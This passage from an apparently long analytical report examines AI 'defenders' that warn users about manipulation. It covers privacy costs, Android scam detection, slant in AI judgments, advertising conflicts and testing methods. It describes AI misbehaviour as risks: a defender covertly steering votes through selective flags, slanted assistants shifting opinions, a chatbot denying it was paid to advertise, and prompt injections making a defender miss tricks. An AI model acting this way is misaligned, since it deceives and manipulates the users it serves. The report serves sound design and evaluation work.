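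A hypothetical example illustrates how much this knowledge helps. Suppose 2% of advisers are manipulative and 10% of customers have this fear. Honest advisers bring up care with 10% of their customers, regardless of whether those customers have the fear. Manipulative advisers have bought personal data, so they bring up care with 80% of the customers who have the fear and with nobody else.

| What the defender knows | Manipulative advisers who would write this | Honest advisers who would write this | Chance that this adviser is manipulative |
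|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 8% | 10% | 1.6% |
| That the user has this fear | 80% | 10% | 14% |

If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for speaking up is 9%, and the defender would reach it only with the user model. About six in seven of these flags would still be wrong, and the user model would help less if honest advisers know their customers well enough to bring up care with the right ones. A good note would stick to what the user can check, such as that she never mentioned care and that the plan costs more than similar ones.

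The user could supply this one fact herself, with a rule such as "warn me when a seller mentions care homes". Such a rule reveals far less than letting the defender read all her messages, but it only covers fears she recognises and is willing to write down. At the other extreme, Gwern proposes a model trained on everything the user writes.

### How much force personalisation adds

The case for a user model is weak if persuaders gain little from tailoring their messages to individuals. The evidence on this is mixed, and the largest experiment found a tiny gain.

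Two widely cited studies found a clear effect of personal data on persuasion. In one, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 demographic information about the people it was debating on political topics. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), this raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, enough to give one of two otherwise evenly matched persuaders a 64% chance of winning. But according to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), the comparison was with human debaters. If so, the figure combines the effect of the personal data with any advantage GPT-4 has over people.

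Matz and colleagues (2024) tailored AI-written messages about products, health and politics to the reader's personality, political orientation or moral values. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises the results: people found the tailored messages more persuasive and were willing to pay or donate more. The willingness to pay or donate is stronger evidence of persuasion, since people can call a message persuasive without changing their minds.

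Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that demographic and political data did not make GPT-4's single political messages more persuasive. The warden trial also found no reliable gain. In some conversations, the persuader received the participant's scores on five personality traits and their answers to questions about chatbots, programming and investing. With this information, its success rate changed by −0.2 percentage points for file access, +3.7 for the investment, −18.8 for hiring and +20.1 for the board pitch, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

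With about 30 personalised and 30 ordinary attempts per decision, the margin of error is roughly 25 points either way, so the trial may have been too small to detect a real effect, as Wachowiak and colleagues say. Their much larger simulations also found no gain from personalisation, but the language models that stood in for people may not have the weaknesses that a real person's profile would expose.

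Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran by far the largest test, with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. They personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it.
- They trained the model on data that included such opinions and reasons, along with nine facts about each person, such as age and party.
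- They used all this information to train a second model, which chose the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

On average, personalisation moved opinion by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (margin of error about 0.2), and no personalisation method added more than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points, about five times the average for personalisation.

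*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) also found mixed results for charity appeals. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of its two studies but not in the other. Appeals written for a different kind of person than the recipient consistently did worse than generic ones, so a persuader with an inaccurate profile of someone would do better to send a generic appeal.

These results don't settle what would happen with the care-home message. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) argues that effective personalisation needs richer psychological information than demographics. The warden trial did use personality scores, and the largest experiment used people's own reasons, but neither gave the persuader years of private messages. Even the model without a profile in the largest experiment talked with each person for about seven turns, so it could learn what mattered to them.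 The 0.43 points therefore measure only the added effect of knowing this in advance. An average can also hide a large effect on the few people whose particular fear the persuader has found.

Memory may help a persuader in ways that have little to do with better arguments. *Tailored to you* describes a randomised trial in which giving an AI access to earlier chats led people to see it more as a friend than as a tool. Wachowiak and colleagues also cite research in which language models used people's online data to write effective phishing emails, which trick the reader into revealing a password or sending money. An email about a parcel the user actually ordered is more dangerous than one about an unspecified parcel, whatever the user's personality.

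Personalisation seems to add too little to ordinary political persuasion to justify the loss of privacy that comes with a user model. A better reason to build one is to protect the user from attacks that exploit their particular circumstances, where the evidence is limited but the losses can be large. This suggests giving the defender a few relevant facts, such as which parcels the user is expecting, before giving it a personality profile.

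### What the defender's records would expose

People reveal a great deal in ordinary chats. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages, and half the users had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history.

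The researchers then removed the messages in which people stated details such as their age, gender or religion. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, the model that AI Watchdog uses to detect manipulation, to infer three traits from the remaining messages. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history contained most of the clues to country and gender. Removing names and explicit details therefore does little to make a chat log anonymous.

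The model's mistakes are as worrying as its successes. It tended to assume that users who discussed technical topics were men, that those who wrote fluent English were American and that those with contemporary interests were young. It therefore mistook half of the women for men and about half of the Pakistani users for foreigners, often American or British. It did not correctly identify a single user aged 45 or over, so a defender that relied on such guesses would be worst at recognising older users. Such a defender could also give them warnings suited to somebody else, which may backfire, as the mismatched charity appeals did.

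Other researchers have used language models to infer more intimate details. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes, including clinical ones, from the single most revealing conversation. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) describes work by Peters and Matz, who found that language models could predict personality from social media posts about as accurately as software trained for the purpose.

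Building a profile of a user from their chats takes little skill. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a short prompt for listing every stable trait, habit and goal a model can infer from a chat, with a reason and a confidence score for each. A thief who obtained a defender's stored conversations could use a similar prompt to profile the user in minutes. The thief wouldn't need to do this if the defender had already listed the user's weak points, such as "fears care costs" and "agrees to things late at night".

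The defender can also reveal facts about its user through what it writes. *InferPriv* (2026) tests whether assistants with memories of their users do this. It shows a second AI only an outgoing message and gives it three guesses about the user's private characteristics. If the defender suggested that the user ask, "Would this plan stop my children having to pay for my care?", she would reveal to the broker what frightens her. She could ask about the plan's total cost instead, which would serve her nearly as well.

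The records also contain private information about other people. A user may have agreed to let software read her messages, but her sister did not, and the sister's replies may mention her own debts or a child's illness. The software in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) infers, among other things, information about family, networks and relationship dynamics from people's ChatGPT histories, so a user model can describe people who have never used the product.

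Designers can reduce this intrusion without eliminating it. The defender could keep a conclusion ("worries about care costs") and discard the sister's message, though the conclusion would still come from something she said in confidence. It could also ignore conversations with friends and relatives, but then it would miss manipulation by people the user knows, and the user would have to tell it about the fear directly.

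### Protections and their gaps

If the defender runs on the user's phone, the provider doesn't have to receive the conversations. Small models may be good enough for this. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, a defender no more capable than the simulated user cut the persuader's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and one as capable as the persuader cut it to 10.8%. But a local defender still has to go online to look up a fee or check a claim. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) shows that this activity can reveal the user's traits, especially demographic and occupational ones, to anyone watching the connection, even when the agent itself runs locally.

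Open-weight models could keep conversations on the user's device, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues have not yet run AI Watchdog's classifier that way. The classifier has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even at half a byte each, they would take up about 35 gigabytes, more than an ordinary phone can hold in memory. The app around an open model can also still upload whatever it reads, so users need to be able to inspect the app as well.

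Encrypting a profile stored on the user's phone makes it unreadable to someone who steals the phone or copies the file. But the defender has to decrypt the profile to use it, and malicious software on an unlocked phone could then read it too. A relative or partner who knows the passcode could also read it, and for some users that person is the one manipulating them.

If a stronger model is too large for the phone, the provider can run it on secure hardware, meaning servers designed so that even the provider's own staff can't see the data being processed. Before sending anything, the phone can check that the server is running the approved software. But the user has to trust the chip maker and whoever inspected that software, and possibly no one outside the provider has inspected it.

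**Deletion.** Data that no longer exists cannot leak, but a provider may not be free to delete everything. Zaman and Garimella mention that some chat logs are now kept under court order. Deleting a message also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it in training, or the copy on the other person's phone. A defender that deletes everything each night can't detect a friendship that turns into a sales pitch over three months. A sensible compromise might be to delete the raw messages after a few weeks and keep a short list of facts that the user can read and edit.

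**Keeping the data apart from the model.** Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argues in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025) that people's personal data should sit in a store separate from the AI systems that use it. His reason is that building AI and securing data take different kinds of expertise, so each can improve without waiting for the other. He sets six requirements for the store:

1. It can hold many kinds of data, from emails and transactions to preferences that other systems have inferred.
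2. Different AI models can use it, so the user isn't tied to one.
3. It can prove that its data are accurate.
4. The user decides who sees which parts and when, can withdraw access, and can check who has looked.
5. It is secure against people who try to read the data and people who try to change it.
6. Ordinary people can use it without security training.

In the care-plan sale, the defender might query the user's data store only to check whether she has listed care costs as a sensitive subject. It would get a yes or no and never see the sister's messages. If the user changed defenders, she could keep her data store and revoke the old defender's access to it.

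The fifth requirement is especially important for a defender. Most discussion of privacy is about who can read a user's data, but a persuader could do as much damage by adding a false entry such as "experienced investor, comfortable with high risk". The defender would then have less reason to object to a dangerous fund. Schneier proposes letting users see and correct the data an AI uses, which would help those who check it.

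Separation still leaves some problems. Once a model has received an answer, the store can't take it back, and a provider could slowly rebuild the profile from hundreds of small answers. Keeping all the data in one place also makes the store a very attractive target. Detailed permissions are hard to use, and most people faced with a long list of them will click "allow". If the store can prove that its data are accurate and complete, as Schneier suggests for a loan application, a lender or broker may start to insist on seeing them. Schneier, who works for Inrupt, a company developing this kind of technology, doesn't claim that it is ready. He thinks no current AI system comes close to being both discreet and trustworthy enough for such data.

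### Scam detection on Android phones

Android's scam detection is a defender that people already use, on a very large scale. Google offers it in three main forms.

| | Phone calls | Text messages | Enhanced Protection for texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default setting | Off | On | Off |
| What it reads | Speech in calls that could be scams | Messages from people not in the user's contacts | Suspicious conversations |
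| Where the analysis runs | On the phone | Mainly on the phone | Partly on Google's servers |

The version for calls is the most private. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the phone does not store or send the audio or a transcript. If a scam seems likely, the phone vibrates, makes a sound and displays a warning, and the user can end the call or tap "Not a scam". Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* adds that the feature never runs during calls with the user's contacts. It started on Google's Pixel phones and is now reaching Samsung's Galaxy S26 series in the United States.

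The phone also beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes to let the other person know that the feature is on. Few defenders give third parties any notice. An honest caller who objects can hang up, but most won't know what the beep means. A practised scammer probably will, and can suggest moving to another app.

Google's announcement of scam detection for texts, *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, says that all message processing stays on the device. But scam detection is part of a wider spam filter that sends some data off the device. According to a Google help page, the filter uploads any web links for checking, and Google temporarily stores the phone numbers of senders who aren't in the user's contacts. Google may also briefly process unencrypted messages and use signals from them to improve its AI models.

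If the user reports a conversation as spam, the phone also sends Google the sender's number and the last ten messages from that sender. Google's employees and contractors may read them, and Google uses reported conversations to train its models. In a group chat, a report can affect people who have done nothing wrong. Google may also notify the user's mobile carrier. Users can switch the whole filter off, but they can't turn off only part of it, such as refusing the link uploads while keeping the warnings, unless Google provides a setting for that.

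On 23 October, *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams* (Li, 2026) reported on Enhanced Protection, a mode that gives up more privacy in return for a stronger model. Users who choose it let Google's cloud-based Gemini models analyse suspicious conversations. The processing happens in secure hardware that Google calls Private AI Compute, according to *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026). Google itself gives the assurance that nobody can look inside. The user decides for both sides of the conversation, since the stranger who sent the text has no say in where it goes.

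It is hard to tell how well any of this works. *Google To Expand Android Scam Detection To More Devices* reports Google's statement that the feature flags more than five million suspected scam calls and texts a month, but nobody can calculate an accuracy rate without knowing how many of them were scams. Google also describes an IT professional who hung up on a fake bank call after a warning, which shows only that a warning can help. Google acknowledges on its help page that the system is "not 100% accurate".

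Google often cites outside evaluations, most recently in *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026), which claims the highest level of built-in scam protection. Google commissioned the previous year's assessment, Leviathan Security Group's *October 2025 Mobile Platform Security & Fraud Prevention Assessment* (2025), which compared the security features of four phones. Having more features doesn't make a phone's scam detector accurate. AV-Comparatives' *Mobile Security Review 2026* (2026) is independent, but it measures battery use and protection against malicious software. No independent tester appears to have published how many scam conversations Android's detector catches or how many honest ones it flags.

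*It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) tested five language models on phone scams. Three caught every scam during the call, but for most models only 70% to 77% of the flags on artificial calls were correct. When the models judged the whole call afterwards, at least 95% of the flags were correct. A warning after the call is of little use, so the extra false alarms are hard to avoid.

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested its detector on 76 harmless text conversations that began the way scams do. The detector wrongly flagged five of them (6.6%, with a margin of error from about 3% to 15%), mainly because of strangers who texted a wrong number and kept chatting. Some real scams begin the same way, and Moon (2026), in *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages*, reports that Google itself uses a "wrong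 number" text as an example of what Enhanced Protection can catch. These prototypes are not Google's system, and a commercial product trained on far more data may do better.

As Google describes it, scam detection needs little information about its user beyond their contact list, and it doesn't check messages from those contacts. This protects the privacy of friends and relatives. However, *Staying One Step Ahead* also promises better detection of romance scams, in which a stranger builds a relationship over time before proposing an investment. A victim who saves the stranger's number will presumably lose the protection just as the relationship becomes dangerous. To prevent this, Android could keep checking recently added contacts for a few months, but it would then also read messages from some real new friends.

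Some protections avoid the problem by not reading the conversation. When a call appears to come from a participating bank, Android can check with the bank's own app whether the bank made it, and hang up if not. Google says this has blocked more than three million fake calls to customers of two Brazilian banks since June 2026. The check needs no user model or recording. But it would not have stopped the care-home message, because that came from a real broker.

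## How a defender can steer its own user

A defender that kept every private fact to itself could still mislead its user, because it chooses what to warn her about. Suppose her town is voting on whether to close the high street to cars. In the week before the vote, each campaign sends her ten messages, four of them manipulative. The Yes campaign's four use a photograph of a road accident in another country. The No campaign's four quote unnamed "experts" who predict empty shops. The defender flags the four manipulative Yes messages and none of the No messages.

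A defender can steer its user even if every flag is correct and each note quotes the sentence at fault. This can happen if, by polling day, the user has seen proof that four of the Yes campaign's ten messages are manipulative, but no such proof about the No campaign's ten. If she gives each flagged message half the usual weight, the Yes case shrinks to the equivalent of eight messages while the No case stays at ten. If she concludes that the Yes campaign is dishonest, she will discount its six honest messages as well.

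The usual measures would barely reveal the problem, because the defender's precision is 100% and 16 of its 20 verdicts are right. The slant shows only when someone calculates recall separately for each campaign, which gives 100% for Yes and 0% for No. Developers could build such a defender by accident if they collected most of their examples of manipulation from one side's campaigns.

### Routes of influence

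A defender's steering is hardest to notice when it leaves a message unflagged. A flag gives the user a reason to reread a message and disagree with the warning, but she has no such reason to reread an unflagged one. She may also trust the unflagged message more because others were flagged, which is known as the implied truth effect.

The wording of a flag matters too. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that the same facts leave a different impression depending on which comes last. A defender could write "the shops may lose some customers, though the leaflet exaggerates the number" or "the leaflet exaggerates the number, though the shops may lose some customers." The second version makes the No campaign look better. Warnings are also mostly negative, which may make them more influential. In *First Impressions*, an experiment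 with 278 people on Amazon's AI-written review summaries, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that negative summaries changed opinions of a product more than positive ones, and that people often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

Some warnings depend on the defender's own opinion of what the user should decide. Wachowiak and colleagues told their warden to step in when the person it protected was "showing signs of being swayed inappropriately", which requires a view about which way the person ought to go. The warden could use arithmetic to form that view in the investment scenario, but in a local vote it would have to rely on whatever it absorbed in training.

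A defender that argues back also chooses which argument to use. It could answer the claim about empty shops with trade figures from similar towns or with the number of pedestrians injured on the high street. Both replies might be accurate, but the second changes the subject to pedestrian safety, the Yes campaign's strongest issue.

Finally, people get into the habit of deferring. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. When the system disagreed with them, they switched to its answer about 33% of the time. The researchers report that interacting with the system made people more biased themselves. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, which used a simulated medical diagnosis task, concludes that people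 can repeat a biased system's errors when they later work alone. A user whose defender has been right about fund fees for a year has a better reason to defer than these participants had, but that record is little evidence of its judgment about a referendum.

### Experiments with slanted assistants

Researchers have studied slanted AI help mostly in writing, search and conversation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had set to favour one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided.

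That shift is about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.22), and the assistant that criticised social media shifted views by a similar amount in the other direction (d = 0.19). A shift of 0.22 means that a randomly chosen person from the assisted group would hold a more favourable view than a randomly chosen person from the unassisted group about 56% of the time. The effect is small, but the task took only about six minutes. Few people noticed the slant. Of those whose opinion the assistant supported, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it contradicted.

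Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, later ran two more experiments with 2,582 people in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools while GPT-3.5 offered slanted suggestions. On a five-point scale, their attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured than those of people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, perhaps because the suggestions arrived while people were making up their minds, as a defender's notes do.

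The second experiment used GPT-4 and topics such as fracking and the death penalty. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work if it appeared beside the biased suggestion itself, which is roughly what a defender does with a persuader's messages.

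Talking with a politically slanted assistant can change users' decisions as well as their opinions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans play a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each participant then discussed the budget with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

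About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, and they seemed to be swayed as much as those who did not. Fisher and colleagues caution that the experiment may have been too small to detect any protective effect of noticing it.

A manipulation detector might not catch a slanted defender. In the budget conversations, the conservative, liberal and neutral versions did not differ significantly in the persuasion techniques they used, so a detector that looks for tactics would have found about as many in the neutral version as in the other two. The versions differed in what they emphasised. The conservative one talked about safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about a fairer society. In a separate task, on two topics that liberals tend to support, even the neutral version moved participants from both parties in the liberal direction. It may have had a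 hidden slant, or people may just have liked the policies better once they knew more about them.

Search summaries can have a similar effect without any conversation. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that slanted summaries shifted people's attitudes, intentions and support for policies towards the side the summary favoured. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, which is a reason to be careful about where a defender's notes appear.

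None of these experiments used a slanted defender. A defender writes far less than a writing assistant or a chatbot, so its influence on any one occasion could be smaller. But it presents itself as the user's protection against bias, so a user who is wary of a campaign may not think to question the software that warns her about it.

### Slant in judging what is manipulative

The experiments used assistants that researchers had slanted on purpose. Phan and colleagues tested ordinary models for slants that nobody had asked for. They paired topics with similar roles on the American left and right, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and the right to bear arms, and asked each model to argue for and against both. A second AI system used a list of 38 techniques to compare the framing in each pair of answers, and separately rated how helpful each answer was.

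| Model | Even framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

All of these models scored well below 100% for framing, which would mean that the judge found no difference in any pair. In one example, GPT-5.5 declined to write a blanket attack on Islam and offered a narrower critique, but supplied a long list of harms when asked about Christianity. Either answer might seem reasonable to someone who saw only that one. The two versions of Grok also scored very differently, which suggests that an update could change how even-handed a defender is.

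The scores need to be interpreted with some care. The judge was itself GPT-5.5, though the ranking of the models held when other leading systems judged. A model may also be right to treat two politicians differently because they did different things. And the test measured how models write, whereas a defender mostly has to classify what others have written.

The evidence on classification is thinner. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research finding that language models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones. It also cites a comparison in which GPT-4's judgments of news sources leaned slightly left of people's. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work showing that models label too much text as propaganda and react strongly to loaded language,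 name-calling and expressions of doubt. It also describes research that found a systematic bias across models when they evaluated propaganda hostile to the United States. The slant can therefore be national as well as partisan, which matters for users in countries where criticism of American policy is common.

Unequal ratings don't prove a slant by themselves, because one group of outlets may be more accurate or one campaign may send more manipulative messages. To check for a slant, a tester can give the defender the same message twice and change only the side it supports. Wachowiak and colleagues raise a similar concern, that their warden might be more suspicious of some value systems or demographic groups than of others. Their trial could not reveal this because its four scenarios involved no such groups.

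### Interference from outside

Outsiders can also influence the user through the defender. A message or web page containing a prompt injection could lead the defender to overlook a trick or repeat a claim in its own notes. The user would then get no warning, or a mistaken note from a source she trusts, without seeing the cause. Checking facts does not fully solve this, since *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that even truthful evidence can manipulate what AI agents believe.

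A persuader may find it easier to attack the defender's reputation. If the broker tells the user that her assistant takes money from rival funds, she may ignore a correct note about the fee. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) measured the effect of a similar accusation. The study recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to change their minds.

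Some participants first read a short message saying that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. Others read a fuller message that also described donations and remarks by the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The fuller message reduced the average change of mind by 28% (margin of error from 16% to 40%), and the shorter one by 23%. Of the people who read no message, 34.4% gave up the mistaken belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the fuller message. People who read the fuller message also wrote more and argued more, so they were not just ignoring the chatbot.

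DiGiuseppe and Robison used only accurate information in these messages, but the messages still made people less receptive to accurate arguments. An invented accusation might work as well if the user can't check it. The defender is in a poor position to answer such an accusation, because if it flagged criticism of itself as manipulation, it would also protect itself from true criticism. It would do better to send the user to evidence it doesn't control, such as independent test results.

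### How far to trust it

Trust is calibrated when a user relies on the defender as much as its record warrants. This is hard because she installed it to judge persuasive messages that she can't judge well herself, so she can't easily judge its verdicts either. The warden trial showed that people will trust a defender without knowing how often it has been right.

The user can check some verdicts, such as a note that gives a fee and a link. But if she checks 20 flags and all are correct, the share of wrong flags could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. She also learns nothing about the messages the defender let pass. In the high street vote, she could have checked every flag, found no errors, and trusted the defender more, even though it was misleading her.

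How much a user should trust a defender's note therefore depends on the kind of claim. She can rely heavily on the parts she could verify in a minute, because someone would soon notice if the defender got those wrong. She should treat the rest, such as a judgment that a leaflet is "fear-mongering", as the opinion of an adviser whose politics she doesn't know.

### Checks on the defender

Testers can write messages themselves, so that they know which ones are manipulative, and count how many the defender catches on each side. Suppose the defender catches 90% of one campaign's manipulative messages and 60% of the other's. A test would need about 30 manipulative messages from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 90% and 80%, it would need about 200 from each side. This is a job for testers because no user will collect that many messages or know for certain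 which ones are manipulative.

Phan and colleagues ran a test of this sort with matched prompts and found unequal treatment that was "only detectable in aggregate". But a provider can tune its defender to cases it has seen, so testers need to write new ones and repeat the test after every update.

**Symmetrical rules.** A developer can require the defender to apply the same standard to every side. Phan and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts to train a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to treat paired subjects alike. Its score for even framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%, above every other model they tested. They had to reward both qualities at once, because a model rewarded only for balance learns to hedge and refuse, while one rewarded only for helpfulness argues for whatever the user asks. A defender that learned to hedge would put a mild caution on everything.

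A more basic limitation of the training is that it gave the highest reward for framing to answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and the truth isn't always in the middle. For the same reason, a defender shouldn't have to flag both sides equally often. If the No campaign sends eight manipulative messages and the Yes campaign sends two, a fair defender should flag all ten. It should apply the same standard of evidence to both campaigns, and matched cases can show whether it does.

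The defender could show the user a monthly count of its flags, such as "flagged four of ten Yes messages and none of ten No messages". The case for this is indirect. Slants are hard to see in a single answer, and many participants in the experiments missed them. A count would have made the problem in the high street vote easy to see. It would not show whether the campaign or the defender was responsible, so the record should also let the user open a few unflagged messages chosen at random. But Fisher and colleagues' results suggest that recognising a slant may not be enough to resist it.

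A standing notice that the defender may be biased would probably have little effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison told one group that AI systems can show bias and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". ChatGPT changed their minds about as much as it did the minds of people who saw no notice, though the experiment can't rule out a reduction of up to about a sixth. The warnings in Williams-Ceci's second experiment also failed.

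Orchinik and Rand's warning worked much better, perhaps because deliberate manipulation alarms people more than unintended bias does. The messages about a rival party also had a clear effect, but they made correct arguments less persuasive. A defender that described its slant in strong terms might therefore lose its user's trust even when it was right. With a narrower notice, such as "in tests, this assistant missed more manipulation by the No campaign", she would at least know which unflagged messages to reread.

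A second defender can catch manipulative messages that the first misses. Suppose each misses 40% of the No campaign's manipulative messages. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% will get past both. But false alarms also increase: if each wrongly flags 5% of honest messages, together they flag nearly 10%. These figures don't hold if the two defenders make the same mistakes, as they may when they derive from the same model. The best evidence for a second voice comes from Rahman and colleagues' debates, where people who heard an AI argue only for the wrong answer did much worse than people who also heard an opponent.

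Users may not choose a second defender that would correct the first. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) found that people on the left and right tended to overlook bias in statements that matched their own politics, and considered those statements more trustworthy. A No supporter might try several defenders and keep two that are lenient toward the No campaign, because those seem the most sensible. An app could avoid this by picking the second defender at random from several that have passed the same matched tests.

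## Who controls the defender

Unless the law gives the job to somebody else, the provider (the company or body that builds, runs and updates the defender) has to write the matched tests, decide what counts as a pass and choose which defenders an app may offer. It also has to settle questions about manipulation that philosophers and trained annotators have left open, such as whether omitting a fee counts, and its answers apply to every user.

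A popular defender therefore has more power than a biased friend or newspaper. Suppose 10,000 people vote in the high street referendum and 4,000 of them use the same defender. If an update leads 3% of those users to switch from No to Yes, 120 people change sides and the margin moves by 240 votes. If the 4,000 relied on hundreds of advisers with different leanings, many of the switches would cancel out.

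A provider can weaken the defender with a small update, such as changing one sentence in its instructions or raising the score at which it flags a message. Users would notice only that their assistant flagged fewer messages. The provider could also raise the score only for some senders, such as companies that buy advertising from it, and to users this would look the same as those companies becoming more honest.

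### Advertising and the provider's own sales agents

A provider that sells advertising earns money from the kind of message its defender is supposed to question. Its staff could end up protecting advertisers without being told to. If a new version of the defender cut ad clicks by 5%, engineers might keep adjusting it until the clicks came back.

The defender's advice is also a good place for an advertisement. In the fund sale, a note could correctly warn about the broker's fee and then recommend a cheaper fund whose manager had paid for the mention. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested how well people notice such placements in an ordinary chatbot. Their 179 participants thought they were assessing a chatbot's personality while it helped them with tasks such as planning meals. For some participants, the software inferred their interests from the chat, picked a matching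 product and had the model mention it subtly in its answers. When an answer contained an advertisement, one group of these participants also saw a "Sponsored" link below the answer.

About half of the people who had the link (29) did not notice it, and only four clicked on it. Between 67% and 88% of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant reported that the chatbot said no when asked whether it was being paid to advertise. With GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the one without advertisements, and some mistook the advertising links for sources.

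Each group had only about 30 people, so the ratings are imprecise. The researchers also tested just one label and put an advertisement in every answer where one was remotely relevant, probably more often than a commercial provider would risk. They point out that rarer advertisements might annoy people less and be even harder to spot.

ChatGPT began showing advertisements in the United States in February 2026. By October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the business reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in under 200 days.

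OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that OpenAI matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements they have interacted with. It labels the advertisements, displays them apart from the answer, and doesn't show advertisers the chats. During the test it also kept them away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. This separates advertising from answers much more clearly than the chatbot Tang and colleagues tested, whose answers were full of hidden advertisements. But outsiders cannot check whether ChatGPT's answers are independent. OpenAI also reports no effect on its measures of consumer trust, which is weak evidence, since Tang and colleagues' participants trusted their chatbot too.

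Google is moving closer to the arrangement in the experiment. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October the company extended advertisements in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries, added them to follow-up questions in the United States, and promised to label them clearly. Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%* reports that Google also plans to put sponsored recommendations inside AI-generated answers. Google already runs a widely used defender, Android's scam detection, alongside its advertising business. The two rarely conflict while the defender looks only for scams in calls and texts, but they would if it started to comment on sales pitches from Google's advertisers.

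A provider may also run the persuader. In September OpenAI began testing sponsored agents, chatbots that speak for a business after a user responds to its advertisement. CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that OpenAI labels these agents and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers. American online businesses can now publish a similar agent for free. Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that OpenAI builds each agent from the business's instructions and product list, keeps the transcripts, and does not let businesses bring their own agents.

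If OpenAI offered a defender for these conversations, it would be judging agents it had built for its own customers, so it may have the strongest reason of any company to overlook a hidden sales target. It would also be the best placed to detect one, because it has the agents' instructions, much as DISARM had the persuader's plan.

### Fear, engagement, owners and states

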